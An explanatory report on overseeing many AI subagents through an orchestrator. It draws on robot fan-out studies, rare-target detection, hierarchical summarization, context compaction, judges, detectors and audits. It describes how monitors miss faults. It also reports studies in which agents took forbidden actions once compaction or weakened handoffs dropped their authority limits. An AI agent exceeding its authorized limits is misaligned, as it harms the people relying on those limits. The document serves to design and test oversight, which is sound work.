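A robot that can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can serve 10 of them. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect times, or how long each robot can work alone, to work out which teams one person can manage. In a mixed team, the robots' shares of the person's time cannot add up to more than 1, so five robots that each need a tenth leave room for two that each need a quarter.

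In practice, interaction time grows with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. An operator takes longer to check when there are more robots, and longer to recall what one was doing when their situations vary more.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze for 10 targets. In each of two competitions, eight people raced for prizes with 18 robots apiece. The researchers counted how many robots were moving at a time, on average:

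| Type of robot | Active robots, many obstacles | Active robots, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People kept more robots moving when the robots could work alone for longer, as the formula predicts. But a robot in this maze stopped when it needed help, so the problem was easy to see. A subagent that has gone wrong often keeps working and sends reports that look normal.

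Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by giving unattended robots random goals. The results were too high because, in practice, people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead and set short goals for robots they did not trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person believes it can. An orchestrator could make the opposite mistake and leave a subagent alone for too long.

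### Waiting and unnoticed trouble

The formula also leaves out the time that a robot spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time *WT*:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and does not realize the machine needs help. In the example above, an average wait of one minute lowers the fan-out from 10 to 5.5, and an average wait of two minutes lowers it to 4. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit alone would lower the fan-out from 10 to 7.

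In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Problems the operator had not noticed caused a mean delay of 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 seconds for dealing with a drone and 35.0 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the delay in the 7-event session and 72% in the 13-event session. Some operators left a drone circling because they forgot to give the order to fire, and others let one fly into a danger zone.

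Using the delays from the harder session, Cummings and Mitchell calculated that the fan-out was 36% to 67% lower than the original formula predicted, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest reduction, 36%, came when the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. People using another version, which warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. But only three people used each version, and because everyone had four drones, the experiment did not test the predicted limits directly.

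### Four, eight and twelve robots

In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), people in a simulated search-and-rescue mission directed 4, 8 or 12 robots and used the robots' cameras to look for victims. Performance improved from 4 robots to 8 but got worse from 8 to 12, while the operators' workload rose with each increase.

*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) compared people who did the whole search job with people who did only part of it. With 12 robots, people who both steered the robots and searched their camera images found half as many victims as people who only searched the images while the robots followed set routes. Yet they explored about as much ground as people who only explored. Steering seems to have taken attention that they needed for noticing victims, and the researchers recommend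 automating the steering.

An orchestrator that both plans and checks the work, as Cursor's executor agent did, might likewise keep its subagents busy while missing more of their mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the operators were looking for victims they had been told about, not for mistakes by their robots.

### When faults are rare

If subagents are reliable, an orchestrator seldom sees a fault, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

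Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an orchestrator works as people do, it could be good at catching common problems, such as arithmetic errors, but poor at catching rare ones, such as fraud.

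Whether a language model would also miss more targets when they are rare depends on why people do. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the additional misses when the letter was rare. Mind wandering has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

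Another proposed cause, that searchers demand stronger evidence when they expect few targets, could affect a model. An overseer with a *d*′ of 2.49 can detect 80% of faults with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it sets its threshold to be right as often as possible, in theory it will detect 89% of faults when half the reports are faulty but only 37% when 2% are, even though its ability is the same. Telling it that a missed fault is far worse than a false alarm should lower the threshold.

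Most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing searchers down and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered known targets through the task. Participants missed fewer targets and still raised few false alarms, but the benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags to monitor their screeners. A designer could monitor an orchestrator in the same way by planting known faults among its subagents' reports, which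 would at least measure how often it detects faults of that kind.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models miss more faults as faults become rarer. The closest is Mao (2026), *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, in which three small models repeatedly called a tool that failed at rates between one call in 5 and one in 10,000. When Mao required an explanation after every failure, the explanations were longest when one call in 20 failed, averaging 28.4 words. They averaged 17 to 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. But the models could tell from the request that something had happened, so the length of their explanations does not show whether they would have noticed by themselves.

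Rare faults also make most alerts false, as in the earlier example with 2 faulty reports in 100. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that flagged 84.7% of runs with an attack and 22.1% of runs without one. If 2% of runs involve an attack, only about 7% of the monitor's alerts are correct.

### Trust in a source that is usually right

People also check automated systems too little. As a result, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says, they overlook problems that the system did not flag and act on its advice when it is wrong. According to research that Mao reviews, operators check a system less as its failure rate falls. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. A person supervising many reliable subagents would face both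 conditions.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested language models for a similar kind of trust. They asked models to judge whether code was vulnerable to attack, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, while others wrongly listed a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and 11 model configurations.

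False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Instructions to be more sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate call raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

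This is a bad sign for orchestrators, because subagents' reports consist largely of assurances, such as "every payment matches an invoice". The models in the experiment believed reassuring claims, but they judged each function separately, so the experiment didn't test whether a long record of correct reports would make them trust a source more.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by models that checked other AI systems' work on compliance tasks. Elaborate accounts of how the work had been done made some of these models confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss more errors. Asking subagents for longer accounts of their work could therefore increase false alarms as well as context load. The results may differ from Liu and Gao's because the evidence of any error was always visible in the compliance tasks, whereas Liu and Gao's models had to notice that something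 was absent.

### Applying fan-out to an orchestrator

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes putting an orchestrator between a person and many agents so that the person doesn't have to follow the details. The orchestrator then has a fan-out of its own. If each subagent works for 10 minutes before it reports, and the orchestrator takes 20 seconds to read the report and reply, the orchestrator's fan-out is 600/20 + 1 = 31. If reports also wait an average of 20 seconds before the orchestrator reads them, its fan-out falls to 600/40 + 1 = 16.

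These figures assume that the orchestrator notices faults in the reports it reads. If it accepts a faulty report, the fault remains until a later check catches it, if one ever does. This delay adds to *WT*, and as *WT* grows, the fan-out falls towards 1, however fast the orchestrator reads.

An orchestrator can also run as several copies at once, and three copies could serve 93 subagents by the first calculation. But both versions of the formula assume that the machines' tasks are independent. Like the intermediate agents in a tree, the copies would miss conflicts between reports sent to different copies, unless they shared what they had read.

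Sharing control of the same robots has not clearly helped people. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) gave pairs of operators 24 robots, either 12 each or all 24 in common. Pairs who divided the robots searched a somewhat larger area, but neither group found more victims than the other.

The larger problem with the formula is that it treats every review alike, even though each one adds text to the orchestrator's context. An orchestrator that is always busy completes 180 reviews an hour at 20 seconds each. If each review adds a 1,500-token report and a 500-token reply, the context grows by 360,000 tokens an hour. Starting from 9,000 tokens of instructions and plans, it passes 200,000 tokens after 96 reviews, or 32 minutes. By then, each of the 31 subagents has reported about three times. Three reports from each of 31 subagents add as much context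 as one report from each of 93, but the formula counts only the number of subagents.

The orchestrator's own verdicts stay in the context too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores make a model's later judgements less independent, for example when it scores a revised version of the same work. An orchestrator that has approved a subagent's first report may therefore judge the second less independently.

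Clearing the context between reviews would remove both the text and the verdicts, but the orchestrator would then have to reread the assignment and any earlier reports it needed for comparison, much as a robot operator has to spend time recalling what a robot was doing. If rereading adds 10 seconds to each review, the fan-out falls from 31 to 21.

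## Hierarchical summarization and independent checks

An orchestrator that clears its context between reviews still needs a record of what its subagents did. Hierarchical summarization can supply one by summarizing pieces of the work separately and then summarizing the summaries. This keeps every context short, but any summary can omit the detail that would have exposed a fault. Designers can reduce this risk by specifying what the summaries must contain, or by adding checks that do not depend on the orchestrator's context.

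### Summarizing one set of traces

In the company accounts example, five subagents each produce a 40,000-token trace. A designer could process the traces as follows:

1. Software splits each trace into four pieces of 10,000 tokens, which makes 20 pieces.
2. A model summarizes each piece in 500 tokens, starting with a fresh context each time.
3. The model combines the four summaries of each trace into one of 500 tokens, then combines the five trace summaries into a 500-token summary of the whole job.
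4. At every stage, the model flags anything suspicious and records which piece it came from.
5. The orchestrator reads the final summary and reopens the original piece behind any flag it wants to check.

The model reads 212,500 tokens in total, slightly more than the traces contain, but never much more than 10,000 at once. The orchestrator reads 500 tokens instead of 200,000, plus 10,000 for each piece it reopens.

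The bookkeeper's account number appears in one piece of the supplier trace and one piece of the payroll trace. The model can't compare the two until it writes the final summary, and then only if two rounds of summarizing have kept the number from each trace.

### From novels to monitoring

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers used this method to summarize books with versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens. The models summarized short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Each summary was typically a fifth to a tenth as long as its input.

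People who had read the books rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as some human-written summaries did, but the model's average score was significantly lower than that of people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the individual summarizing tasks because errors accumulated from level to level. In another test, a separate model answered questions about stories better from the second-highest level of summaries than from the final one (21.0 against 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers), because the last round of summarizing had removed useful details.

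Some errors arose because the model saw only one passage at a time. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model summarized a man's request for the heroine's hand in a dance as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also warn about themes that build through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears even though it runs through the whole book, and the bookkeeper's fraud could disappear in the same way.

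*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic adapted the method to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A single interaction may not show whether someone who asks Claude to click a button is testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A model therefore summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then summarizes many of these summaries together, usually those of one user, assigns a level of harm, and cites representative interactions that a person can open. The model is told to flag both the known harms described in its instructions and any others, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not mention.

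Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. If 2% are seriously incomplete, a report on 300 interactions would rest on about six such summaries. Sumers and colleagues give no separate figure for harmful interactions, which matter most. Reviewers also opened the underlying text only when the second-stage summary suggested a violation, so they would not have seen misuse that the summary left out.

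### Compaction, folding and text outside the context

Agents now also summarize their own histories, a process called compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction has become the main way agent software manages long tasks, and it usually starts well before the context is full. After several compactions, an agent is working from a summary of summaries, so its early history has been summarized several times even if no other agent was involved.

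Context folding applies the idea to one subtask at a time. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent opens a branch for a subtask, works through it, and then replaces the branch's steps with a short account of the outcome. The researchers trained the agent to do this with reinforcement learning. On research and programming tasks, it matched or beat agents that kept their full history, while using an active context one-tenth the size. It also did significantly better than agents that relied on ordinary summaries.

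*ACON* (2025) improves the instructions for writing summaries. It finds tasks that an agent completes with its full history but fails with a compressed one, then revises the instructions to prevent such failures. This cut the peak number of tokens by 26% to 54%. Agents completed more tasks than with earlier compression methods but slightly fewer than with the full history, and the compression took extra time and computation.

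*Recursive Language Models* (2025) keeps the full original text outside the model's context, so nothing is lost. The model writes code to search the text, prints short extracts, and sends longer passages to other model calls. In the accounts job, a few lines of code could collect every bank account number from all five traces and list the duplicates, but the model would still have to generate that search.

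### What compaction removes

Most of these results are scores for finished tasks, which can hide what a summary has lost. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured both the scores and the losses. They had recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reproduce research, build programs and train small models, and varied when and how the software compacted the models' contexts. For two models with million-token windows, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to the scores.

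The summaries nevertheless lost some of the rules. In the programming task, the first message told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could reread their own code on disk, which helps explain why their scores held up, but the rules existed only in the context. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

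Most of an orchestrator's instructions about oversight are easily lost in compaction because they describe how to work ("check for signs of fraud") rather than what to build ("prepare the accounts"). After a few compactions, the orchestrator's context might still list the reports it is waiting for but not what to check them for.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what happens when agents lose such rules. Agents never broke the limits on their authority when the original or compacted context included those limits, but they did in 87% of cases when the compacted context omitted them. The researchers chose four areas in which violations were especially common, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. The comparison still shows that the missing limits, rather than compaction itself, caused the violations.

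Information can also survive in a summary but lose some of its influence. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, stopped an agent at many points in its work in a set of simulated apps and compared what it would do next with different versions of its history. They measured how far its choices differed from those it made with the full history, on a scale where 0 means no difference:

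| Most recent part of the history | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Merged into the summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

By this measure, summarized recent events had only about 40% of the effect they had when the agent read them in full. After a compaction, the agent also made more attempts that the apps rejected and repeated more of its earlier actions. Min and colleagues tested only one model here. Their finding matters for oversight because recent events can include tool failures and unexpected results, which should change what an agent does next.

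A summary can also change how certain a claim appears. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text whose wording can make an open question look settled. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in handoffs between agents. A subagent may be unsure that it read a figure on a blurred invoice correctly, but the next agent receives only the figure.

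### Do summaries keep rare facts?

Whoever writes a summary has to guess what later readers will need. *KVMem* (2026) explains that no lossy method can always keep the right information, because two different histories can produce the same summary, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell which one occurred. For example, "Every payment matches an invoice" is true both of honest accounts and of accounts in which the bookkeeper invented the supplier.

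Before language models became common, researchers had noticed that summaries can omit rare events. *Towards Personalized and Human-in-the-Loop Document Summarization* (2021) describes attempts to detect attacks from summaries of network traffic. The most common method grouped similar records and left out infrequent anomalies, and random sampling did not guarantee that any would be included.

Tests of language models find a similar weakness. In *FABLES* (2024), readers of recent books found that between 33% and 65% of summaries, depending on the model, failed to mention key events. *Gavel* (2026) tested newer models on summaries of 100 legal cases. The models did well on basic facts such as the filing date and the judge's name, but struggled most with rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of the cases.

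The models' summaries left out many items on *Gavel*'s checklist that a chunk-by-chunk reading of the case documents found. The chunk-by-chunk reading raised recall by 28.2 percentage points, from about 47% to 75%, and by 45.9 points for related cases. The checklist covered known kinds of information, so the test does not show whether either method would preserve unexpected information.

Dividing documents among subagents can also lose isolated facts. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) assigned one subagent to each document and had a stronger model combine their findings. On 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, this system scored 58.1 out of 100, while a single model that read everything scored 68.0. The subagent system cost 38% as much. On questions about a single fact, the single model scored 86.6, while the subagent system and two simpler search systems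 scored between 69 and 74. The subagents used a cheaper model and read only the extracts that their searches returned, so summarizing may account for only part of the gap.

These studies show that summaries often lose uncommon facts. None of them planted anomalies in agents' traces and counted how many remained after each layer of summaries, so they can't show how often an anomaly in a subagent's trace would reach the orchestrator.

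### How losses add up

If each layer passes on 80% of anomalies, independently of the other layers, 51% (0.8³) get through three layers. For 95% to get through, each layer would have to pass on 98.3%.

Evidence of the bookkeeper's fraud is harder to preserve, because both account numbers must be kept in two successive summaries, which happens in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases. Even if the model that writes the final summary always notices the match, it reports it only 80% of the time, so the orchestrator learns of the fraud in 33% of cases. Summaries are also much less likely to include an ordinary account number than an obvious anomaly. If each number has a 20% chance of being kept in each summary, both reach the final stage in fewer than 2 cases in 1,000.

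The survival rate may change from layer to layer. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, about two-thirds of the rules survived the first compaction. If each later one had kept the same share, less than 2% would have remained after the tenth, but about a third did. That implies that the later compactions kept about 93% on average. Perhaps a rule already in one summary looks important to whoever writes the next. Runs with ten compactions may also differ from shorter runs. If anomalies behave the same way, they are most likely to be lost in the first summary, and designers should concentrate on what it keeps.

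Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate these losses from other causes of failure. They express the score of a divided system as a share of the ideal score and split that share into three factors:

*ρ* = *ρ*(task) × *ρ*(aggregator) × *ρ*(model).

The task factor is the best result anyone could obtain from perfect reports in the required format. The aggregator factor measures how well the agent that combines the reports uses them when they are perfect. The model factor covers the workers' mistakes. If these factors are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, multiplying them gives about 41% of the ideal score. Perfect workers and a perfect aggregator would raise this only to 50%, because the required format can't hold the rest of the information.

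One of their examples shows how to improve the task factor. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, each worker must return the two smallest numbers in its part, because the two smallest in the whole list may both be in the same part. Similarly, to find a bank account shared by a supplier and an employee, each subagent must return every account number it has seen, even though none of them looks unusual.

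Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference to looking up a single value, and it improved results for summarizing, answering questions and finding numbers. It did not help with identifying an unnamed character in a script, because the clues were scattered across the dialogue. In a test with one model, overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens helped little overall. The experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. Newer models handle long texts better, so splitting should help them less, but it would still separate the clues.

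### Reports that keep more of the evidence

Requiring fixed fields in every report is a direct way to keep summaries from dropping known kinds of information. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with warnings that should have stopped an action. In one example, a reviewer found that nobody had approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff described the approval as a formality, and the next agent requested the send action even though it acknowledged that approval was missing.

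Warnings stated directly in the handoff always survived. Several rounds of compression weakened or removed 97.2% of warnings, compared with 27.8% when the compression preserved the record's structure. The researchers then added four fields to 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, stating whether to stop, what was missing, who could resolve it and what the agent could do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the next agent recognized the warning rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and the share with a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. The stop field mattered most, since recognition reached only 40.6% without it.

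These figures probably overstate the benefit in practice. The researchers filled in the fields with correct information, whereas a subagent might leave them blank or get them wrong. They also instructed the next agent to obey explicit blocks and to treat caveats as optional.

Fields cover only the faults that a designer anticipates, but software can check the fields without a model. Zhou's design for OrchVis turns each goal into conditions that a program can test, flags conflicts between goals and lets the user expand the details. Zhou has not yet evaluated the design. It also calculates a score from the share of conditions met. Exceptions need separate treatment because the share is 95% when 19 of 20 essential conditions hold, even if the failed one is the bank account check. OrchVis therefore also reports whether each goal has been achieved.

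A separate channel for exceptions would send a subagent's concerns straight to the orchestrator in their original wording. Suppose subagents flag 60% of the anomalies they encounter, and summaries independently include 51%. Together, the two routes would report 80% to the orchestrator. Like management by exception, this channel works only for problems that workers recognize, so it would miss the shared bank account, and it also produces false alarms.

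Links from the summary to the trace let the orchestrator check a claim before acting on it. Wu and colleagues noted that a reader could trace an isolated fact through the tree of summaries to the original passage, and Anthropic's citations serve the same purpose. A link helps only if the summary mentions something worth checking. Salle and colleagues saved each agent's entire history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but this never improved scores, and one model did worse. A link to a specific 10,000-token piece should be easier to use than a file containing everything.

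### Passing on the complete state

Some tasks avoid the problem because everything the next agent needs fits in a short message. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh agent, which received the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, completed the task without an error.

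Several agents voted on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With one error per 1,000 answers and no voting, the chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as Meyerson and colleagues did, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable.

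Voting cannot correct shared mistakes, so to reduce them the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which often came from confused reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

An orchestrator's task is seldom this convenient. The positions of 20 disks fit in a few lines, and the researchers supplied a strategy that determined each correct move. In the company accounts, nobody knows in advance which of thousands of details matter. A complete state also doesn't show how it was reached. In Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, the notes reproduced wrong balances as accurately as correct ones. The voting in the puzzle prevented such errors, but it would not have found one already in the record.

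The method could still work for part of the accounts job. Subagents could write every payment and account number to a shared database, so the summaries wouldn't have to include them. The orchestrator's context would stay short, and a program could search the complete record.

### Tests that software can run

An ordinary program does not get worse at checking as the orchestrator's context grows. It can compare every account number in the payroll with every one in the supplier list, whether five subagents or five hundred collected them.

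*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested two such checks on agents that had to gather figures with tools and report a total. The first recalculated the total from the tools' results, and the second checked that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures without flagging any of 63 correct runs. A statistical monitor trained to recognize normal runs caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of correct runs. On 120 later runs, the two checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

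The tasks suited this approach because each had a definite total and a known list of required calls. The checks also relied on the tools' results being right. If a tool returned a plausible but wrong number, only an outside source could reveal the error. Likewise, a program that compares payments with invoices would accept a forged invoice if the amount matched the payment.

### Judges with a fresh context

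A judge is a model that evaluates another model's work. A judge that starts with a fresh context can read a whole trace without adding to the orchestrator's load, and earlier verdicts can't influence it. Judging all five traces in the accounts job would take 200,000 tokens, but the orchestrator would read only the verdicts.

A cheap monitor can save money by watching every step and calling a judge only when something looks suspicious. Dubey simulated this arrangement with an assumed judge that detected 90% of faults and raised false alarms 2% of the time. The arrangement recovered 83% of the detections that the judge would have made by checking every step, with 8% of the calls.

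Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts. It detected 54.8% of faults and raised false alarms 5.2% of the time. With these rates, the recovery of detections fell from 83% to 43%. The 83% came from one run of the simulation, but the average over five runs was 82%, so chance does not explain the drop. The saving in calls remained, so a designer who looked only at the number of calls would not have noticed the problem.

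If 2% of reports are faulty, only about 18% of alerts from a judge with the measured rates would flag a report that is actually faulty. A stronger model might do much better, but its designers would have to measure its rates on their own agents' work.

The judge and the monitor missed different faults. The judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which something had corrupted the agent's information. In the same set of runs, the monitor caught all of the corrupted-information cases. Using both can therefore be worthwhile even when neither is reliable alone. But a judge that reads one trace at a time can't detect conflicts between traces, so separate judges for the supplier and payroll subagents would both approve the bookkeeper's work.

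### Detectors that learn from successful runs

Training a detector on faults requires labeled examples, which are expensive. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a detector called OAT on 100 successful runs. OAT learns how a language model's internal representations of the steps change over a normal run. It then scores each step of a failed run by how far the step departs from the expected path.

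OAT was 200 to 5,000 times faster than asking language models to find the faulty steps. Its F1 scores were also 20% higher on the kind of task it had trained on and 7% higher on others. These tests used runs that had already failed, so they don't show how often OAT would raise false alarms during sound runs.

A designer can set OAT's alarm threshold using its scores on other successful runs. If 5% of normal steps score above the threshold, a successful run of 50 steps will contain an average of 2.5 flagged steps. An orchestrator would need a stricter threshold or a rule that combines several flags.

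An unusual step may also come after the step that caused the fault. For example, an agent might search the wrong folder and then report that it cannot find a document. That message may stand out more than the search, which looked normal. Flagging the message alerts the orchestrator to a problem, but retrying from there would not correct the search.

Detectors may also need retraining for each system. Dubey's monitor was trained on runs by one small model and performed no better than chance on another, wrongly flagging 75% of that model's sound runs. After retraining on the second model, it distinguished sound runs from faulty ones fairly well. An orchestrator that adds new kinds of subagent may therefore need new examples of normal work for each.

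### Random audits

An auditor can read a random sample of traces in full, whether or not anything has flagged them. If it checks 10% of reports and recognizes every fault it sees, it has a 10% chance of catching a fault that appears in one report and a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching a fault that appears in ten. The fault would have to appear in 29 reports for the chance to reach 95%. If the auditor recognizes only 80% of the faults it sees, the chances for one and ten reports fall to 8% and 57%.

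Sample audits therefore detect recurring problems better than isolated ones. They could reveal that all the subagents tend to choose poor sources, as Anthropic's early research agents did, but would probably miss one fraudulent payment. A designer can compensate by auditing every report above a certain value and sampling the rest.

Audits also measure how well the other checks work. If an auditor finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen reports that the orchestrator accepted, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted reports are faulty, assuming the auditor would have recognized the faults. The auditor should also start with a fresh context, because an orchestrator that audits its own decisions has already read the summaries that misled it.

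### Making a warning effective

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, there was often contrary evidence that agents did not use, so a better detector helps little unless a warning changes what happens next. Dubey tested ways to correct 55 runs that had produced a wrong answer. The software returned each agent to the last step at which it had gathered information and let it continue from there. Retrying alone corrected 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed corrected 45%, and adding details of the error, which often included the correct total, corrected 36%. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and did not make any correct answers wrong.

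This method worked when the agent had good information but made a mistake. When a tool was broken, retrying returned the same bad result, so it was more useful to stop the run early.

Software can also block an action until someone has resolved the warning. Sun, Wang and colleagues found that instructing an agent to check its authorization before acting reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the warning was still weakened or missing in 95.3% of the handoffs. Any agent that read those handoffs later would still have a misleading record.

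### Comparing the remedies

The table matches each remedy to one of the three failures of oversight. Its token figures are rough estimates for the five traces in the accounts job:

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical summaries | Not noticing, because the orchestrator reads less | About 212,500 tokens | Rare details and facts split between traces |
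| Fixed fields | Evidence not arriving | A few hundred tokens per report | Faults that nobody anticipated |
| Channel for exceptions | Evidence not arriving | A few hundred tokens per exception | Faults that subagents do not recognize |
| Links to the trace | Ineffective response | 10,000 tokens per piece opened | Anything the summary does not mention |
| Complete state | Evidence not arriving | The size of the state at every step | Errors already in the state |
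| Software tests | Not noticing | Few tokens, but time to write them | Faults that break no exact rule |
| Fresh judge for every trace | Not noticing | 200,000 tokens | Conflicts between traces |
| Random audit of 10% | Not noticing | 20,000 tokens on average | Most isolated faults |
| Retry that names the failed check | Ineffective response | About one extra model call per run | Faults that no check has flagged |

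The effective way to catch the bookkeeper's fraud with the least work is to combine a field for account numbers with a program that looks for duplicates. Judging every trace would take far more work and still miss the fraud. A judge that reads the trace is much more likely than a duplicate search to catch an invented figure within a single report.

Most of this work grows in proportion to the number of subagents, but it doesn't have to lengthen the orchestrator's context. False alarms can still lengthen it if the orchestrator opens every flagged trace itself. Having a second, fresh judge read those traces instead would take about the same number of tokens, but the orchestrator would receive only a short verdict on each.
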